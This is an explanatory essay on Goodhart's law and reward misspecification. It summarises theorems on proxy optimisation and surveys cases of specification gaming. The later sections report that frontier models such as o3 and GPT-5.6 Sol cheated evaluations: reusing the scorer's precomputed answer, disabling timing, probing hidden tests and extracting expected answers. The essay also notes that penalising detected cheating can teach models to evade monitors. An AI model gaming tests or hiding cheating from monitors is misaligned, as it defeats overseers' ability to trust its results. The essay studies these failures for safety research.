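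A year later, Barnett put his point more simply: language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, not with the rigid literalism predicted in older thought experiments. This is good evidence about everyday requests but weaker evidence about formulas, because the user gives an instruction in ordinary language and the model isn't searching for the outcome that scores highest under its own moral judgement. To test the function Barnett describes, someone would have to connect the model's verdicts to a strong optimiser and examine the results. The optimiser might also look for ways to tamper with the model's judgement, such as wording descriptions to win approval.

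One reviewer of Barnett's post called the question perhaps the most important one under discussion, but thought the discussion had made essentially no progress. In 2026, Marklund and colleagues still described considerable disagreement about how likely dangerous misalignment is. Their theorem offers a way to quantify the question. The bound counts all the information the proxy has about r*, including what a model learned from human writing. Sixteen gigabytes is about 32,000 times the 4 million bits of the worked case, but only one part in 60 million of a million terabytes. A trained model could well hold enough information if the smaller figure is nearer the truth, but no existing model comes close if the larger one is. Marklund and colleagues didn't measure the baseline or the attainability for any real system.

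Barnett also argues that it would be unfair to demand more than human-level judgement, since Yudkowsky himself located the missing information in the wisher's brain. This seems right as a reading of Yudkowsky's essay, but an ordinary person's judgement is reliable for the plans that people usually consider. Suppose a judge, human or machine, wrongly gives top marks to one terrible plan in a million. Someone who shows the judge ten plans will probably never notice the flaw, but an optimiser that searches through a billion terrible plans will find about a thousand with top marks.

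## What happens when a strong optimiser is given a slightly wrong formula?

The judge's rare mistakes, which matter only to a strong optimiser, are an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives the usual wording in *Against Proxy Optimization*: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

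In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four ways a measure can fail. One of Neth's examples, counting steps as a stand-in for health, can illustrate them all. Suppose an insurer pays its customers by the step. The customer with the highest count in the country probably has a faulty counter, because picking the highest reading also tends to pick a large error (*regressional* Goodhart). Going from 3,000 steps a day to 8,000 does most people good, but we can't infer from that what 80,000 would do (*extremal*). Some people walk a lot because they are healthy, so a sick person who walks as much won't become as healthy as they are (*causal*). And a customer can raise the count by tying the counter to a dog (*adversarial*).

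Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, and some measures make good targets. AlphaZero, for example, maximised the results of its games and became very good at chess. In several recent proofs, researchers try to establish when the intended objective must suffer, and by how much.

### A formula that leaves something out

Suppose a household robot can work for ten hours a day, spending *a* hours tidying and *b* hours looking after the cat. The family wants to maximise ln *a* + ln *b*, so doubling the hours for either job is worth the same to them. But the robot's formula is just *a*. At first the robot does two hours of each job and stands idle for six.

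| Tidying (a) | Cat (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The robot uses up its idle hours first, which doubles the true value. After that, it can only gain hours by taking them from the cat. Once the cat gets less than 25 minutes a day, the family is worse off than at the start. By then the formula's value is 9.58 out of a possible 10, so all the net harm happens in the last 4% of the scale. That harm grows without limit as the cat's time approaches zero. The best division, five hours each, has a true value of 3.22, but the robot never reaches it.

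Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern is quite general. Their model has any number of attributes that people care about. More of each is better, each uses up resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The robot's formula includes only some of these attributes. Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the resources for an attribute in the formula.

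Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this becomes arbitrarily bad. For every level of true value, the set of states that are within the resource limits and at least that good must be *compact*, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops true value below that level. If this condition holds, optimising any formula that omits an attribute will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Diminishing returns, like those of the logarithms, are roughly enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about how the robot searches, so a better search algorithm wouldn't help.

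"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only two of these in the formula. Whichever two they choose, the total value rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimises the formula.

Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If a fixed rule reserves one hour a day for the cat, the robot ends up at a = 9 and b = 1, and the family is better off than before. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, although a bad formula can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

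He proposes a simpler condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds when some attribute omitted from the formula is above its lowest level today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's. When it holds, optimising the formula to the end must leave people worse off. The family's situation meets this condition if the cat's share can fall to a hundredth of an hour, but not if the rule reserves an hour for the cat. The condition only requires people to rank states, not to say how much better one is than another, and it seems plausible wherever something important goes unmeasured. Like Theorem 1, it covers only where the optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there.

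Neth also distinguishes doing worse than the best option from doing worse than before. With the reserved hour, the wrong formula leaves the family 1.02 worse off than the best division of hours would, but 0.81 better off than if they had changed nothing. If the burden of finding and using the true formula would exceed 1.02 in the same units, they should keep the wrong one. Herrmann (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about delegation. Trusting a machine with every problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but trusting it with a particular kind of problem can be the best choice despite significant misalignment, because the machine may be more accurate or able to do more.

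### Freezing, stopping and rewriting

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the formula leaves out. In the example, b then stays at 2, a rises to 8, and the robot stops at a true value of 2.77, which is 0.45 less than the best division would give the family. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under this restriction and with a suitable formula for the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. The larger difficulty is knowing what to freeze. Anyone who could list all the unmentioned attributes would have done much of the work needed to include them in the formula, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly.

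*Early stopping* requires less knowledge. The family lets the robot optimise and switches it off at the first sign that life is getting worse. In the example, they would also stop it near a = 8. Karwowski and colleagues have suggested a similar strategy for reinforcement learning. Neth finds it plausible, for public policy as well as for machines, but lists what can go wrong. The harm may come late, so that the cat seems fine for weeks. Something unrelated may make life worse, leading the family to stop a robot that was helping. The robot also has to let them switch it off. Even when early stopping works, it avoids a worse outcome but doesn't lead to the best one.

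Once the robot has stopped, the family can write a new formula. At a = 8 and b = 2, a little more tidying is worth 1/8 per hour and a little more care for the cat is worth 1/2 per hour, so the robot should move hours to the cat until both jobs get five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections of this kind lead to the best state if the formula always includes the attributes where a little more is worth the most and the least, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Neth replies that somebody would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and a person who could do that would not need a proxy.

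### Everything mentioned, in the wrong proportions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only formulas that omit an attribute. Neth calls these *subset proxies* and points out that a formula can also include every attribute but combine them too simply, or track something that merely correlates with what people want.

Such formulas can do just as badly. Suppose the designer remembers the cat and writes a + 0.9b. Moving an hour from the cat to tidying loses 0.9 points and gains 1, so the robot moves every hour, and the cat gets nothing even though its weight is nearly the same. Now suppose long hours on one job wear the robot out, so that its limit is a² + b² ≤ 50 instead of a + b ≤ 10. The best division is still five hours each. With the same formula, the robot now spends 5.26 hours on tidying and 4.73 on the cat, and the family loses less than 0.01. The harm done by a wrong weight therefore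 depends heavily on which trade-offs are possible.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They consider formulas that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people would. An optimiser will end up on the frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. Some formula of this kind will reduce human value to η or less if and only if the frontier contains a point that people value at η or less. Their example is a restaurant agent whose formula rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one such formula, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and abandons satisfaction completely. Still, including every attribute in the formula rules out pure waste, because the agent will lower satisfaction only if that lets it serve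 more meals.

Another small error is to reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the proxy gives a large reward for the real goal and one twentieth as much for a stepping stone towards it. Suppose the tidying robot gets 100 points for finishing a room and 5 points for each minute it holds the toy box, which it needs for the job. If finishing a room and waiting for the next one takes 100 minutes, doing the job earns about 1 point a minute, not counting the points for holding the box. Standing still with the box earns 5 points a minute, so the robot does that and never puts a toy away.

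### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect formula is safe to optimise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

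A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Leaving out fine distinctions seems like an easy way to write an unhackable formula. Suppose a robot spends each hour tidying, mopping or resting. The family values these at 2, 1 and 0 points, but the designer treats the two kinds of housework as equal and writes 1, 1 and 0.

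| Policy | True return per hour | Proxy return per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Always tidy | 2 | 1 |
| Always mop | 1 | 1 |
| Always rest | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy 60%, rest 40% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mop 70%, rest 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The proxy is unhackable for the first three policies because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it scores tidying and mopping equally. Once the robot can mix activities, the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one, as the last two rows show.

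Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens when there are enough policies. If the set of policies contains an open set (some policy together with all small variations on it), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The proof uses the fact that an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. For each reward, the return rises fastest when these frequencies change in a particular direction. Unless that direction is the same for both rewards, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. In the example, the robot can tidy 2% less, rest 1% less and mop 3% more, which raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof, which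 also applies when the set contains only policies within a small margin of the best, so training a robot until it is nearly perfect doesn't remove the problem.

The outlook is better when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to it but is still unhackable, as with the first three rows of the table. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, that the frequencies of the policies must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose a robot tidies for 0%, 50% or 100% of the time and otherwise rests. Any reward will favour more tidying, favour less tidying or treat all three policies alike, so a proxy can only match the family's ranking, reverse it or be useless. The correction is minor because policies seldom line up like this. Whether the list is finite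 matters more in practice. Someone choosing among a few finished programs can use a rough formula safely, but reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy by small steps, which is where the reversals occur.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that a correct formula doesn't prevent the problem if the machine's model of the world is slightly wrong. On a large set of policies, two models that give different rankings will put some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one model rates all policies the same. Here the size of the reversal has a limit, which grows with the square of how far ahead the machine plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities are off by at most one in 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two models can't rank a pair in opposite orders if both put the gap in value between the policies above 0.01. With a discount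 factor of 0.99, that limit rises to 1.

### Worse, harmful or catastrophic

The definition of a hackable pair compares two policies only with each other. In the table, the robot that mops 70% of the time is worse than the one that tidies 60% of the time, but both are much better than no robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

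They measure performance against two reference values. The *baseline value* V∅ is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the machine, and anything lower counts as harm. But a robot that knocks over a vase is already below the baseline, and few people would call that a catastrophe. The second reference, the *orthogonal value* V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. More exactly, it is the expected value of a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and whose probabilities have the shortest possible description as a program. Performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

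$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

where η runs from 0 to 1. At η = 1, the machine has wiped out the whole difference between the world as people have arranged it and a world arranged without regard to them.

In a toy example on a grid of 48 by 48 squares, one square is good to be near and another is bad. People have already moved the state of the world towards the good square and will continue to do so. The baseline value is 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from their progress so far and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. A machine that lowers the total to 7 has done harm, but undone only about a tenth of the benefit.

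Marklund and colleagues also give an example from the building game Minecraft, in which a designer has spent a long time making a city. Two very short programs can generate worlds without the designer's help, one by filling every cell at random and the other by filling every cell with air. Neither produces a city, so the orthogonal value amounts to losing it. That is still better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. Only a malicious machine would be likely to build that, and most researchers instead fear a machine that destroys the city while pursuing something else.

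In an early version of their paper on how much information a formula needs, Marklund and colleagues used a different lower reference, the average result of a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal. They dropped it because nobody can take for granted what such an agent would achieve, and their new definition makes no assumption about that. This definition depends on the programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity does, but they dismiss languages with a very short name for the perfect city as pathological.

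### One wrong entry in a table

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a formula must be to keep a strong optimiser from causing a disaster. In their simplest model the world has a finite number of states, and people give each one a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The designers can guarantee that the machine's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. They call a formula *catastrophic* if human value approaches the lowest possible level as optimisation pressure grows without limit. This definition is much stricter than Marklund and colleagues', because it covers only the very worst case.

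In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Each train can go straight on or turn. Turning takes longer, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| straight | turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| turns | straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| turns | turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

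The agent is right about three of the four states, but a perfect optimiser will still crash the trains. A weak optimiser might do some good, as in the burning building. If a crash has a one in a million chance without optimisation and the other three states are equally likely, an optimisation pressure of 10 under the same exponential rule raises the average human value from 0.67 to 0.87. At a pressure of 200, the trains crash more than 99.9% of the time.

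Theorem 4.1 shows that if people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic formula within the guarantee exists if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. A single wrong entry is therefore enough. With 30 switches there are about a billion states, and a formula could be right about all but one of them and still lead the optimiser to the worst. If people do regard some states as perfect, the formula must also be wrong about each of those, because otherwise a perfect state would tie for first place. Provided that people assign at least three different values, k perfect states raise the number of errors needed to k + 1. In a continuous world, perfect states don't give this protection. Cross and colleagues make a formula by adding a very thin spike to people's true values at the worst point, and the spike can be thin enough to meet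 any limit on how often the formula and the true values disagree.

The theorem proves that such formulas exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked formula as not particularly natural. Training tends to favour simple functions, and a formula that is right a billion times and then ranks a crash above everything else seems more complicated than a correct one. But a learned formula is most likely to be wrong about disasters, because designers have few examples of them to train on.

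The result is more useful as a warning about testing. Someone who checks 1,000 random settings out of a billion has about a one in a million chance of finding the wrong entry, but running the optimiser and checking the setting it selects reveals the error at once. This check has to be repeated whenever the optimiser improves, since a stronger one may select a state that the old one never reached. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the same difficulty with code, where a more capable model may write a sophisticated program that passes every supplied test but still has a subtle bug on an input nobody tried.

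### Heavy tails and limits on the optimiser

The size of the rare errors matters more than how often errors occur. Suppose the proxy score of a plan is its true value plus an independent error, and an optimiser picks the plan with the highest score out of a million. If value and error follow the same bell curve, half of the winner's lead comes from its true value, which is about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Now suppose the error is *heavy-tailed*, for example with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x. The largest error in a million plans will be around 1,000. No plan's true value comes close to that, so the winner is the plan with the largest error, and on average its true value is no better than that of a plan picked at random. Cross and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues (2024), who found conditions under which this is likely in language models trained on human feedback.

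A common precaution is to keep the machine close to a policy that people already trust. A proxy often correlates with the true reward in the situations a trusted policy gets into, but the correlation may break down elsewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues note that hacking in this sense need not be harmful, since the reference policy may be very good, and that comparison with a single reference can't distinguish a slight loss from a large one.

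For language models, developers usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trusted original model. Because this is an average over everything the new model does, it can stay small while heavy-tailed errors raise the score enormously. Suppose the new model follows the original 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise chooses plans whose error exceeds 100 million, which the original would choose with probability 10⁻¹⁶. The average score rises by at least 100,000, while the divergence is only about 0.04 bits. The true value hardly changes, and if those rare plans are harmful, the model does harm one time in 1,000. If the chance of an error exceeding x were e⁻ˣ instead, the same rise in score would require a divergence of more than 100,000 bits, so a limit on divergence would prevent it. Even where the limit works, it rules out good plans that are far from anything the original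 model does.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, closes the loophole by limiting each plan separately. It takes the plans a trusted source would produce, keeps the top fraction q by proxy score, and picks one at random. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was from the trusted source. If q is 10%, a plan's probability can rise from 10⁻¹⁶ to at most 10⁻¹⁵, however high its score.

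In the burning building, where a rescue had a 10% chance and the explosion one in a million, a quantilizer with q set to 10% produces a rescue 99,999 times in 100,000 and an explosion once. That is far better than the exponential rule did at a pressure of 10. But the risk of an explosion rises as q shrinks, reaching 1% when q is one in 10,000 and 100% when q is one in a million.

But a quantilizer can't do better than the best plans its trusted source occasionally produces. If only one plan in a billion would save the mother, then q has to be about one in a billion to find it reliably, which can also make a disaster a billion times as likely. The limit on risk also weakens over a series of decisions. A robot that makes 20 separate choices with q at 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy.

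## How do trained systems satisfy the formula and miss the intent?

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there instead of racing, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. According to the original account, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it still scored 20% more on average than human players.

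Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from DeepMind, blame badly designed *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal. (Strictly speaking, the game's makers had done the shaping, for human players who already knew what a race was.) Shaping can't change which policy is best if it is *potential-based*. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, such as progress along the course, and pays the agent at each step

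$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

In the discounted sum, all the Φ terms cancel except the first. If the race never ends, the added rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀) whatever the boat does, so circling in a lagoon doesn't increase them. But to choose this Φ, a designer has to know that progress along the course is the goal, which the game's score left out.

Dharna and colleagues conclude instead that nobody can judge a reward function without also looking at the environment. If the targets had been elsewhere, the same reward function might well have produced a boat that raced.

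### Collections of cases

DeepMind's post introduced a catalogue of around 60 such cases, collected from older lists and researchers' submissions. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face once the arm had let go, so the arm flipped the block upside down. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

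Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poorer algorithm might have missed these solutions and ended up closer to what the designer wanted. They see the same ingenuity in Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The unexpected move was welcome because AlphaGo was scored on winning, which was what its designers wanted.

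*AI Finds A Way* gathers 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Researchers recount 16 of them for the first time. The others come from papers, interviews and posts, and Dharna and colleagues checked details of some with the people involved. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten people, because they wanted behaviour that surprised researchers who were studying something else. The collection also includes welcome surprises, such as Move 37 and an unexpected design for a quantum optics experiment.

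Dharna and colleagues distinguish failures caused by a flawed reward from those caused by a flawed environment, and experiments with the computer game StarCraft II produced both. In some experiments, the flaw was in the reward. Researchers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, a few of which had shields that recover over time. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again when they could have finished the enemy off. Other experiments did not use such a reward, and the reward they did use was reasonable, but the simulator had a flaw. When agents ran out of the area in which the learning system controlled them, the game's built-in computer player took over and fought quite well. The agents learned to run out of that area, which improved their results.

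Which of the two categories a case falls into depends partly on how people fix the fault. The StarCraft researchers changed what happens at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the case under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for crossing it.

Some of the cases involved physical machines. A controller that DeepMind trained for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. It did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, and it put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The formula had no term for strain. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

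In another case, an agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon of the game NetHack. It achieved an unprecedented success rate of 40%, but mostly without leaving the first level. The agent sought out, killed and ate a yellow mould, which makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game better.

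The collected cases prove that these failures happen, and with very different kinds of optimiser. Dharna and colleagues also conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". They may be right, but the cases can't establish that, because nobody counted the experiments they came from. Twenty-six failures could mean a rate of one in ten experiments or one in a million. Successes tend to go unreported, which makes failure look more common than it is. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or that somebody quietly fixed, and this makes failure look less common.

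### What happens as the agent gets stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations and paired each with a true reward. They then trained agents on the flawed rewards with increasingly large neural networks, scaling up the size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both rewards.

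In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Flaw in the reward | Example | Cases | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
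| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In one example, a car has to join a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the formula rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little, while larger networks learned to avoid this slowdown by stopping the car on the slip road and never merging.

Suppose 30 cars are driving at 30 metres a second, and a merging car would slow everyone, including itself, to 28. If the car merges, the average speed is 28. If it stops, the average is 30 × 30 / 31, or 29.0, so stopping scores higher. Merging scores better if the measure is average journey time over three kilometres. If the car merges, every car takes 107 seconds. If it waits ten minutes for a clear road, it takes 700 seconds and the others take 100, for an average of 119. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only about one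 part in 31 however long it waits, but the average journey time keeps rising for as long as the car waits.

Anyone who tested only the small networks would have seen cars merging normally and concluded that average speed was a good enough proxy. Checking how well the two rewards agreed would not have given much warning either. Pan and colleagues found that in most of the cases, the flawed reward and the true one were still positively correlated even when the agent was exploiting the difference.

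Training length also matters. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with either of the flawed rewards, but with one of them, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued. The family's satisfaction followed the same pattern when the robot used up its idle hours and then neglected the cat.

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards, so five failures out of nine doesn't show how often ordinary rewards fail. Two of the five are also debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from restricting people who can't yet see a reason for it. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The true reward was to keep costs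 down, but many patients would prefer the proxy, which was to reduce risk.

### Do more capable language models cheat more?

Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from a simulation. Language models have also learned from human writing what people usually want. A more capable language model might cheat more skilfully, or it might have less need to cheat.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model must complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model has information showing that the scorer checks little more than the format of the answers. The researchers count it as cheating if the model makes up an answer without mentioning that the task was missing.

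Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the weaker models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat. The researchers did not determine whether the rate jumps at some point in training, as in the traffic simulation, or rises smoothly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size, but only in one environment. There, cheating became visible only in models that, when probed directly, also showed signs of working out what their evaluator would accept.

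In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a trend in the other direction. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the hidden tests, which combined features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test checks a query that does both. They measured cheating as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

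Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the best had one. Gaps were larger for longer programs. The gap that marked the start of the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table containing memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

This measure can't distinguish cheating from failure. An agent that honestly tries to write an operating system but can't get the parts to work together can have the same gap as one that memorises the tests. Weaker models are worse at writing operating systems, so the gap would shrink as models improve even if none of them cheated.

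*EvilGenie* (2025) counts specific tricks, such as copying the expected answers into the program, and so avoids most of this difficulty. It also found less cheating among more capable models, at least among Anthropic's reasoning models. Whether the task was clear made a much bigger difference. Three commercial coding agents copied in the answers on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous problems, but on about 2% or fewer of the unambiguous ones. (The percentages for ambiguous problems are all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably very few of them.)

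Several experiments suggest that cheating depends on how hard the task is for the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models and found that most cheated more as tasks became harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small models that began to solve problems properly during training and then went back to cheating. The researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards training at each step, and the lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which also trained small models, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising or started to drop.

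Training might encourage cheating more strongly on harder tasks. Suppose a cheat always earns a reward of 1, while honest work earns 1 only when it succeeds. Cheating then earns an average of 0.1 more per attempt if honest work succeeds 90% of the time, but 0.95 more if it succeeds 5% of the time. More capable models should therefore cheat less on a given task, but people also give them harder tasks. *Countdown-Code*, though, found lower rates of cheating on a harder set of problems, presumably because cheating was harder too.

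### What METR saw in frontier models

Some of the best-documented observations of leading models come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI companies' models can do. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is mostly about OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing mechanism.

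METR counted all the runs, including those without cheating, which a catalogue would leave out. It found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which makes it at least 30%, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that this was because o3 could see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR detected no cheating in more than 99% of the HCAST runs, which a reader of its most striking examples could easily forget.

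The true figures are probably somewhat higher. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs, using RE-Bench runs of an older model. A search for unusually high scores found three cases of cheating, and a language model used as a monitor found four, including two that the search had also found. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number found both times. Here that gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, of which METR had found five. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it doesn't allow for cheating that is hard for both methods to spot.

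The agent in the boat race had no concept of a race. By contrast, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR tried instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and they made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had tried its tasks, although they earned more for a better score. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR did occasionally catch them at that.)

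A year later, cheating prevented METR from measuring a model's ability at all. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depends on what counts as success:

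| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation cases of the model cheating and making up research results.

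METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models cheat much less, METR might worry more, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In 2025 it had already warned that a developer who penalises cheating whenever a monitor catches it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that the models had improved or that the monitoring had become less effective. (METR did its 2026 work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.)

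### Three causes

The boat, the red block and the car on the slip road all scored well under a *wrong formula*. The optimiser worked and the scorer measured what the designer had specified, but the designer had chosen the wrong thing to measure. These cases count against formulas, though some count more than others. The stacking formula needed two more conditions, that the top of the red block is above its bottom and that the bottom is lined up with the top of the blue block. Those are easy to write down after watching the video. The cases show that it is hard to get a formula right before an optimiser has tried it, but they don't show that no right formula exists.

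In other cases, the formula was reasonable but the environment or scorer was faulty. "Find the Oracle" is a reasonable goal in NetHack, but the program that checked for it was faulty. o3's program for the graphics chip is a similar case, since people did want a correct result and a short running time. Physical equipment had the same kind of fault in an older experiment that Dharna and colleagues include, where an automated search had to design a circuit that produces a steady electrical rhythm. The search produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. These signals passed as steady because the scorer measured only two milliseconds at a time.

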